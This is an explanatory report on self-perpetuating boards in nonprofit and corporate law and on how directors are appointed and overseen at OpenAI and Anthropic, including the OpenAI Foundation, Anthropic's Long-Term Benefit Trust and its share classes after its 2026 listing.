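# Self-Perpetuating Boards at AI Companies: Who Appoints Them, What Expertise They Need and Whom They Answer To

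## What a self-perpetuating board is

A self-perpetuating board is a governing board whose sitting members choose new members, with no vote by owners, members or the public. The board replaces directors who retire and decides whether to renew directors' terms when they run out. Most American nonprofits work this way, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, a lawyers' guide for founders. Two bodies with power over leading AI developers also work this way: the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors.

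The arrangement is older than the United States. Private companies settled many of the early English colonies, and the charter of one, the Massachusetts Bay Company, gave its members the right to appoint their own successors, according to BoardSource's *A History of Nonprofit Boards in the United States* (2003).

### What a board does

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its company law is the usual reference. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a corporation's business is run "by or under the direction of a board of directors". In practice, boards usually direct the business and leave others to run it. The board hires and can fire the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. It also monitors management and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. A few fundamental steps, such as amending the company's charter, also need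 the stockholders' agreement. Nonprofit boards have much the same job of overseeing senior staff, setting the general direction and approving major transactions (Brakman Reiser, 2003, *Dismembering Civil Society*).

Directors act as a group, and a lone director cannot give orders. Unless a company's charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum decides. Whoever appoints most of the directors can therefore indirectly replace the chief executive. This is why so much argument about AI companies concerns who appoints directors, even though directors do not build or release anything.

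Boards that are responsible for oversight do not always carry it out. Ostrower (2007), in *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, surveyed more than 5,100 nonprofits, and only 32 percent described their boards as very active in monitoring the organisation's programmes. Chief executives completed the survey, so the true figure may well be lower.

### Four ways to fill a seat

When a director resigns from a hospital's board, the hospital's legal form and its bylaws (the internal rules that govern the board) determine who chooses the replacement.

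Suppose first that the hospital is an ordinary company whose stockholders elect its directors, usually with one vote for each share. The stockholders may not want to hold a special election in March, so the default rule, in the Delaware Code's *Vacancies and newly created directorships* (2012), lets the eight remaining directors appoint someone. H2O's casebook note *DGCL Sec. 223* describes this as a power for the interim before the stockholders meet. Stockholders who dislike the choice can elect someone else, and in most cases a majority of the shares can remove a director at any time without cause. Where a company staggers its directors' terms, stockholders normally need cause. A charter can also reserve certain seats for one class of stock. The holders of that class then elect those directors, and only their votes count towards removing them without cause. Anthropic's trust gets its power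 over the company's board through such a class.

Now suppose the hospital is a nonprofit with voting members, perhaps several hundred local residents. Members have rights like those of stockholders, except that they have no claim on the profits. They elect the board, may have to approve a merger, and may be able to sue directors for breach of duty. In California, the board can usually fill the March vacancy itself. But under the default rule in *California Corporations Code section 5224*, it can't fill a seat left vacant by a director's removal, because it might put the same person back. Official comments on a model nonprofit law, printed in the South Carolina House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives*, add that a director who fills a member-elected seat serves only until the members' next election of directors.

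A founder may instead give an outside authority, called a designator, the right to fill the seat. If the local medical school has the right to name one director, it picks the replacement and the other eight directors have no say. A designator has no further powers unless the hospital's governing documents grant them. Sometimes the outside authority is a legislature. Congress made the Vice President and the Chief Justice members of the Smithsonian Institution's governing board, so those two seats change hands whenever the offices do.

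Last, the hospital may have a self-perpetuating board. The eight remaining directors choose someone to serve the rest of the departed director's term, then vote on whether to keep that person when it ends. State laws generally allow directors to vote for their own re-election, though bylaws can impose term limits or set qualifications. California lets a nonprofit with no voting members give its directors longer terms than the usual maximum of four years.

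When the director resigns, then, the remaining eight directors may choose the replacement at three of these four hospitals. Stockholders or members later get a chance to reverse that choice, but nobody outside a self-perpetuating board does. Real boards often mix the methods, with a designator naming two or three directors and the board electing the rest.

### Why charities usually choose their own directors

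Most US charities are nonprofit corporations. To create one, founders file articles with a state official, stating the organisation's purpose. A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn a profit, but it may not pay that profit out to its directors, officers or members. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this ban the nondistribution constraint in 1980. The constraint affects how charities fill their boards, because shares in a company carry both a claim on the profits and a vote. A charity has no shares, so its founders have to decide who, if anyone, will vote for directors in place of shareholders.

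American law has always treated charities as private bodies, even though they must serve some public good. In 1819 the Supreme Court described charitable corporations as private bodies that manage private property according to the will of their donors. In *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, Aprill and Horwitz (2025) similarly describe the modern position, which is that a charity is a private entity that acts on a private view of the public good.

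Most states let founders recruit voting members, but few founders do. Brakman Reiser gives two practical reasons. Elections and members' meetings take time and money, and members seldom catch the scandals that might justify the expense because they face serious obstacles to monitoring the people in charge. Legislators accepted this reasoning when they made voting members optional, and Brakman Reiser accepts it for any single charity. But she objects that thousands of these sensible private choices together leave the country with fewer places where citizens practise governing themselves. Private foundations have even less reason to recruit voting members because their money typically comes from one donor or a few, and charitable trusts do not use voting members at all.

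Having no owners can make a nonprofit easier to trust but harder to oversee. Hansmann argued that customers who cannot easily judge the quality of a service, such as a college education, may trust a nonprofit more because its managers cannot pocket what they save by skimping. The law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund challenge this theory in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), a summary of their work on CLS Blue Sky Blog. They point out that published rankings now offer plenty of information about universities, and that dental practices mostly run for profit even though patients can hardly judge the work. Whether or not Hansmann is right, the ban on paying out profits removes the owner who might degrade the service to make money, who is also the person with the strongest financial reason to watch the managers. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund argue that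 a shared purpose can partly replace the owner's oversight because it motivates staff and restrains managers. If they are wrong, a self-perpetuating board has to do nearly all of the oversight itself.

### Appointment, duty and enforcement

A self-perpetuating board is one whose directors choose their own successors. The term describes only who appoints the board, though people often take it to mean that the directors have no obligations or can't be taken to court. Whom directors owe duties to and who can enforce those duties are separate questions.

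Every director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and with loyalty to the organisation or purpose they serve. Care means paying attention and using ordinary prudence, but courts enforce this duty lightly. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with due care and without a conflict of interest. Brakman Reiser concludes that in practice the duty of care rules out little besides serving in name only and making wildly unjustifiable decisions. The duty of loyalty constrains directors more. A charity's director must put the charity ahead of personal gain and of any other group to which the director feels allegiance.

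In the nonprofit hospital example, the medical school could appoint a surgeon to the vacant seat. The board might then consider closing a teaching ward to pay for a clinic in a poor district, while the school would want to keep the ward.

Although the school appointed the surgeon, her duty when she votes is to the hospital in light of its charitable purposes. Aprill and Horwitz, following earlier work by the law professor Evelyn Brody, hold that this is true however a director reached the board. If the surgeon believes that the clinic serves the hospital's purposes better, she must vote for it. Similarly, the student regent on the University of California's board brings "the voice of the students" but serves on behalf of the people of the state. The law is clear enough, but the surgeon may not follow it, because she knows the school may be able to remove her.

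If she votes to save the ward purely to please the school, patients who lose the clinic almost certainly cannot sue her, because the law of charities gives beneficiaries no governance rights. Courts routinely dismiss students' suits over how their universities invest because the students lack standing, the legal right to bring a case. The state attorney general is the main enforcer of charities' purposes. Aprill and Horwitz note that attorneys general may lack the resources to act, and that when they do act they tend to pursue self-dealing, which is easier to spot and prosecute than divided loyalty.

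If the eight remaining directors had chosen the surgeon themselves, she would owe the same duty and the same party would enforce it. She would have no school to please, but she might feel some loyalty to the colleagues who chose her and who will decide whether she stays.

The power to appoint board members can bring legal duties. In 2010 a federal court in Rhode Island found that Lifespan, a health-care system, owed fiduciary duties to a hospital because Lifespan controlled the hospital's only voting member and, through that member, the hospital's finances and strategy.

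Two other legal forms also matter for AI, and their rules differ. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a stated public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, this duty gives the intended beneficiaries no claim on the directors. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over it. In a listed company, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

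A purpose trust is a set of assets that trustees manage for a declared purpose instead of for named people. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so Delaware's statute, passed in 2008 and amended in 2025, provides for an "enforcer". The trust document can name one, and if it does not, a Delaware court can. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the document can also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. Unless the document provides otherwise, people with no interest in the purpose beyond that of the general public cannot ask the court to appoint an enforcer.

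| Legal form | Who fills the seats | What the directors or trustees must serve | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Stockholders | The company and its stockholders | Stockholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders | A balance of stockholders' interests, affected people's interests and a stated public benefit | Stockholders above a minimum holding |
| Charity with a self-perpetuating board | The sitting directors | The charity, in light of its purposes | Mainly the attorney general |
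| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust document names, often the sitting trustees | The declared purpose | An enforcer named in the document or by a court |

### Why the questions press on AI companies

A charity funded by donations has no investors to give a say in its governance. Companies that build advanced AI need investors' money on a very large scale, and investors ordinarily expect to elect directors in return. Some of these companies have also promised to put a mission first, meaning the public purpose written into their founding documents. When Anthropic announced its trust, it explained that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors. These powers all push the board towards stockholders' financial interests, while the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on people who never dealt with the company. Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) permits directors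 to weigh that harm but does not make them answerable to the people who might suffer it.

One response is to let a body with no financial stake appoint the directors. Similar arrangements have a long record in Europe, where nonprofit foundations control companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg warn against reading too much into those examples. Such foundations own a business mainly for the income, which they give away, and the business pursues profit much as its competitors do. A nonprofit that controls a company to change how it behaves has a harder task, especially once outside investors have influence over the managers. Eldar and Ørberg find that US law offers few safeguards against that influence.

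Placing a self-perpetuating body above an AI company also changes only who appoints the directors. The directors still owe their duties under company law, and the public gains no right to sue them. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust, compare how its trustees choose successors to the practice of a nonprofit hospital. However, an attorney general oversees a hospital's directors, while the trust agreement authorises only the company itself and groups of its larger, longer-standing stockholders to enforce Anthropic's trust.

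## How directors are chosen at OpenAI and Anthropic

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a small group that chooses its own members also appoints directors of the for-profit company. At OpenAI, the board of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's whole board. At Anthropic, the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the seven co-founders control the election of the other three.

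The table lists the seats and their known holders in late 2026. Anthropic's two empty seats were empty in October.

| Seat | Known holders | Who fills it | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the OpenAI Foundation | Bret Taylor (chair), Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano, David Vélez, Robin Vince and others | The Foundation's sitting directors | The Foundation's other directors |
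| Director of OpenAI Group PBC | Taylor (chair), Vélez, Vince and others | The Foundation | The Foundation |
| Trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs; one seat empty | The sitting trustees | The other trustees, who can decline to re-elect a colleague each year |
| Anthropic director, trust seat (four) | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one seat empty | The trust | The trust |
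| Anthropic director, other seat (three) | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and, as of October, Yasmin Razavi | Stockholders, with the co-founders casting 50.1 percent of the votes | The same stockholders |

### OpenAI's two boards

When a director leaves the OpenAI Foundation, the remaining directors choose a replacement. They also appoint, and can remove, every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells ChatGPT. That company's board can in turn dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, which would ordinarily be too little to elect a board. Its hold on the seats comes from a special right, which OpenAI confirmed in a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

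Many of the same people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and Taylor chairs both. Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. After the 2025 restructuring, the Foundation board also included Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. The Foundation therefore largely appoints its own board members when it chooses the company's directors. Its power to remove those directors is odd because its board members would mostly be deciding whether to remove themselves.

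The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their power over the chief executive once, in November 2023, when they fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. Nobody outside the board had a legal right to remove them, and their formal powers had not changed, but they gave up their seats under pressure.

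### The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) under the Foundation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the charity, not to oppose the change. California's memorandum, dated 27 October, sets out the conditions on which its attorney general agreed not to object. Delaware's attorney general announced the end of a parallel review the next day.

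The Foundation kept its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. Charity-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement offers stronger protection than those proposals would have.

On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests. An OpenAI director may think about returns when voting on a new data centre, but not when voting on whether a model is too dangerous to release.

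Many decisions fall between those two examples. Suppose the company wants to release a model in March instead of May to get ahead of a competitor. That is a commercial decision, but it also affects how much testing the company does. The mission-only duty applies once someone has classified the question as one of safety, and the directors and their managers usually decide that.

The agreements give the most concrete power to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It is a committee of the Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers do not appoint its members. It can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

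However, OpenAI can release a model without the SSC's approval. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of staff assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough. If they decide it is, the release goes ahead unless the SSC intervenes. To do that, the committee must learn of a problem and agree on a response in time, which depends on its access to information and staff, discussed in a later section.

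### Does Christiano's appointment meet the rule on separate directors?

The agreements also limit the overlap between the two boards. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the Foundation had one year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the SSC's chair, did not sit on the company's board. All Foundation directors owe a duty to the charity, but those who also sit on the company's board owe a second duty to the company. Outside safety questions, that second duty includes stockholders' interests.

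Kolter, who chairs the SSC, serves only on the Foundation's board. Vélez and Vince joined both boards, so they did not add to the number of directors who serve only on the Foundation's. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became a Foundation director and an SSC member in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, not a director.

Kolter and Christiano therefore make two, so the appointment meets the rule about a month before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment as one that "builds on" the governance structure of October 2025, including the commitments to the two attorneys general, and did not present it as a matter of compliance.

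Two is a low bar, though, because every other Foundation director may sit on both boards. Aprill worries about those directors. With so many directors in both roles, she told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors can object and ask for a vote, but on a board of this size they cannot win one by themselves.

Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. He recuses himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He was one of Anthropic's first trustees.

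### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones in consultation with the company. The short terms give trustees a good deal of power over one another, because a trustee who falls out with the other four can lose their seat within a year without anyone having to prove misconduct.

Anthropic (2026), announcing Bernanke's appointment, said the trustees hold no stock in the company and are independent of its management and investors. But the founders helped choose the original trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

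The original five trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Only Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined later. Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of two open seats in October, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

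The other opening arose when Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might like a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer one, and a ban on owning stock doesn't remove that reason. Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee.

### From one seat to four

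In 2023 Anthropic's board had five seats. Morley and colleagues explained at the time that the trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust's share to four.

The trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps. Kreps resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him as of 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

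The vacancy mattered because it left the board with three directors whom the trust had appointed and three whom it had not: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors holding preferred stock had elected. As loops points out, the chief executive breaks ties under the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic amended in September. If the board had split along those lines, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

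For more than four months, the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but lacked that majority because it had not filled its own seat. It could have done so at any time. The trustees may have been slow, selective or short of willing candidates.

### What the trustees can do

The trust elects and removes its four directors. Its trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's stock market filing, as cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

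Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a particular decision. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in German by Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. As loops reads the certificate, however, Anthropic only has to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else or of most of the company's shares. The trustees can then pressure or replace their directors before the action goes through.

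If loops is right, the trust's veto works only through the board, which might not cooperate because a director's duty is to Anthropic, not to the trust.

OpenAI's SSC has a written power to halt a model's release. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement at Anthropic that a decision to release a dangerous model go to the board, let alone the trust. In principle, Anthropic's directors can take up any question, since a board has authority over the whole business. But a director who wanted to stop a release would need to persuade a majority of the board, while OpenAI's committee can act by itself.

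### Who votes on what after the stock market listing

Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document a company needs to sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. At listing, it had five classes of stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits | When it ends or changes |
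|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | Up to 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes | No expiry |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of the trust's directors | None | No expiry |
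| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three co-founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | Holders lose it if they join a competitor |

The general vote covers most matters that stockholders decide, including the three board seats that the trust does not fill. If investors tried to replace one of those three directors, they would lose even if every Class A share outside the founders' hands backed their candidate, because the Class F share alone would outvote them. Issuing more Class A stock cannot dilute the Class F share's vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that buyers of Class A shares generally cannot affect an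 election "regardless of how they vote".

The seven founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic, but their voting power is far larger. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares out of a total of roughly 17 billion. That total is implied by the 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, that Anthropic put into a charitable fund. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and the Class F share lets them keep control after they do. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements, filed with the S-1, that the charities cannot revoke.

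A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes are cast for a proposal, 60 percent of the Class F votes also count for it, and it passes with 60 percent of the total. A deadlock among the founders would therefore let ordinary stockholders decide that vote, a power the structure otherwise denies them.

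The trust and the founders can thus elect all of Anthropic's directors between them. In an ordinary company, a controlling stockholder would hold both powers, but Anthropic's founders cannot use their 50.1 percent to elect or remove a director in one of the trust's seats.

### The employees' vote

Anthropic's Class E shares give its staff a vote that very few companies offer. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The prospectus cover in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restricts their vote to "certain limited matters".

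One of those matters appears to be the trust itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the two groups could together override the trust's control of four seats.

How much this weakens the trust depends on who can call such a vote, what may prompt it and how large a majority it needs. If it could be called only in a few circumstances and needed a large majority, it would be a way to remove trustees who had gone badly wrong. If management could call a vote whenever it disliked one of the trust's choices, the trustees could oversee the founders only as long as the founders allowed it. In both cases employees would have the deciding votes, and they are not neutral, since many own stock in the company and they work for the people asking for their votes. In 2023, OpenAI's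 employees got a board decision reversed by threatening to quit, and Anthropic's employees have a formal way to do something similar.

### The "controlled company" exemption

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have directors without ties to management choose its board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

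Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. The rule exempts a controlled company from having independent directors choose its nominees, on the theory that the controlling holder can protect its own interests. The result here is slightly perverse, because the controlling holder is a trust set up to be independent of management, and its control is what allows a senior manager onto the committee.

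The trust still makes its own appointments, so her committee seat should matter most for the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders already control those elections, so an independent committee could have done little more than propose other names.

### After the founders

Anthropic's structure has a second phase, which may be decades away. The Class F share disappears once at least five of the seven founders have been gone from their jointly owned company for 90 days. The general vote would then pass to the Class A holders, who could elect three directors. The trust would still elect four, because the Class T share does not expire.

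At that point the board is to divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so that only about a third of the seats come up for election in any year. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century, because annual elections make directors more responsive to stockholders. Anthropic wants to limit that responsiveness. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A shares would need successive elections to fill all three seats open to it, and its directors would still be a minority of the board.

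While the founders remain, they can outvote investors on general matters and, if Mowshowitz is right, overrule the trust with the employees' help. Once they leave, the trust will be the strongest body left. The trustees who matter most may therefore be chosen by people whom the current four trustees have not yet appointed.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. According to the filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is limited, because the new holder would choose most of the directors who decide how much weight that purpose gets.

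### Can investors still end the trust?

Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change or end the trust's control without the trustees' consent. Critics regarded this investor override as the arrangement's weak point. AI Lab Watch warned that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

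It is unclear whether that power survived the offering. The certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contains no override, according to loops. It allows the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, which would take away the trust's seats, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of stock. Loops therefore supposed that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private at the time.

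Outside investors would now find an override much harder to use. If it counts all votes together, no majority of any size can form without the founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the votes. An override that counted each class separately, or counted shares by their economic value, could still give Amazon, Google and other big holders a say. Mowshowitz describes a power held by the founders and employees, not the outside investors critics worried about in 2023, so the threat to the trust's independence may now come from the people who run Anthropic.

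### What has become public, and what has not

For three years, the trust's critics complained that they could not read its rules, and the Journal still described the terms as undisclosed on 22 October 2026. Four days later, as Rijo notes, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its S-1, which made them public.

The trust appears to be a party to a Voting Agreement mentioned in the September certificate, and loops raised the possibility that this agreement binds the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits lists a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but no voting agreement. Voting agreements often end when a company goes public, so this one may no longer matter.

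The trust does not have to make public filings. Anthropic announces new trustees with their credentials and warm quotations, and the OpenAI Foundation announced Vélez and Vince the same way. Neither the trust nor the foundation explains whom else it considered, how its members voted or why a departing member was not re-elected. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge a company's governance when the company has to disclose so little, and that applies to both organizations.

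## The case for boards that choose their own successors

The main argument for letting a board choose its own members is that the other people who might choose them have interests the board is supposed to resist. Stockholders want returns, and managers want directors who will approve their plans. Economists and lawyers developed this argument for boards of charities and universities, which have no owners, and Anthropic adapted it in 2023 for a company with many owners.

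### Trusting an organisation that has no owner

Suppose a donor gives a company $100 to feed people in a famine on another continent. She will never see the food, so the company's owner could probably deliver $60 worth and keep the other $40 without being caught. A contract would not protect her, because she could not tell when the owner had broken it. Henry Hansmann called this contract failure. In his theory, the donor prefers a nonprofit because the people who run it are not allowed to keep the $40, so they have less reason to hold it back.

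Hansmann applied the same reasoning to customers, such as a patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency. This step has drawn the most criticism. The legal scholar Ira Ellman replied in 1982, in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. Hansmann compares only what each kind of manager would gain by cheating. A manager on a fixed salary gains little by cutting corners, but may also lose little when unhappy customers leave.

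The theory works better for donors. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) show when even a founder who cares only about money would choose nonprofit status. Giving up the right to take out profits weakens the founder's incentive to cheat, which reassures donors, volunteers, customers and staff. Glaeser and Shleifer also find that donors would favour nonprofits even without a tax break, because a gift has more influence on what a nonprofit does.

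The public is in roughly the same position towards an AI company as a donor is towards a charity. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer tested a model properly, and they may not find out until something goes wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic both let investors profit from the business, so only the bodies above the companies can offer the assurance Hansmann described. Anthropic's trust holds a share with no claim on profits. The OpenAI Foundation's directors may not take the charity's money for themselves, but the Foundation is a large stockholder and has more to give away when the company does well.

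### Why the directors pick their own replacements

A ban on paying out profits removes the owner but does not settle who should control the managers. In an influential answer, *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the result. They predict that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, a separate group will do the approving and checking. In a museum, for example, the chief executive might propose a new wing and oversee its construction, but the board would approve the plan and check the results because she would not pay for any overrun herself.

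A publicly traded company can let managers hold some board seats and suggest people for the others, because an outsider who thinks the company is badly run can buy its shares and replace the board. A museum has no shares to buy, so if its chief executive filled the board with employees and friends, no outsider could remove them, and donors would have "little assurance against collusion and expropriation of donations". Fama and Jensen argue that this is why nonprofit boards give few employees a vote and often approve their own new members.

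This is a good argument against letting managers choose the board, but a weaker one for letting the board choose its own members, because Fama and Jensen do not compare that method with election by members or appointment by an outside body. Their evidence is that nonprofits with such boards survive, but an organisation with loyal donors and a tax exemption can survive even with quite poor governance.

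Anthropic's trust fits Fama and Jensen's account of who should sit on a self-perpetuating body better than the OpenAI Foundation does. No trustee works for Anthropic, whereas Altman has sat on the Foundation board that is supposed to oversee him. However, Fama and Jensen's reasoning assumes there are no owners, and Anthropic has stockholders who would ordinarily elect the whole board. Taking away their power to elect most of the directors needs a separate justification.

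### Anthropic's argument for its trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, its justification began with externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but a family living downwind of its factory cannot. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities of unprecedented size, from national security threats to economic disruption, before laws and social norms caught up.

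Stockholders would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. For example, a company worth $2 trillion might be able to add $10 billion to its value by releasing a model two months early, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company and do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. The stockholders' expected loss would be $2 billion, so the release would be worth $8 billion to them, but the expected loss to everyone else would be $50 billion.

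The example leaves out the harm that an AI accident could do to investors themselves. A pension fund that owns shares in every large company would lose on its other holdings if an accident wrecked the economy, and in the worst case investors would die along with everyone else, so they have some reason for caution. But an investor has about as much to lose personally as anyone else and much more to gain from the company's success, so investors will tend to accept risks that most people would refuse.

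Directors come to share this appetite for risk because stockholders have power over them and, Anthropic adds, because companies often pay them in shares. PBC status doesn't remove stockholders' power. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports an example from the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis. Suppose that in 2022 Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police the public square. His offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, according to Gadinis, refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties. A PBC's directors would have had more freedom to refuse, but stockholders who wanted Musk's money could then have replaced them with directors willing to sell.

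Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder", a trust with votes but no financial stake. The trustees can replace the directors they elect, which gives those directors a reason to take the public's interests seriously. Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks and stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they might make sure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate future models carefully instead of prioritizing being first above everything else.

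The trust's purpose also requires the trustees to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, so a trustee who tried to block every profitable release would be failing at the job.

According to Morley and colleagues, the founders also believe that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. If the founders are right, the trustees will seldom have to choose between safety and profit. But management can also use this belief to answer any trustee who wants to slow down, by arguing that a delay would make Anthropic lose the lead its safety work depends on. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

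The power to remove directors does influence their choices, but directors respond to other pressures too, as the reversal of Altman's firing in 2023 showed. Anthropic's trustees cannot stop employees from leaving or investors from withholding money. When the company filed to go public, it had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. With commitments that large, its directors have to care what investors and customers think, whoever elected them.

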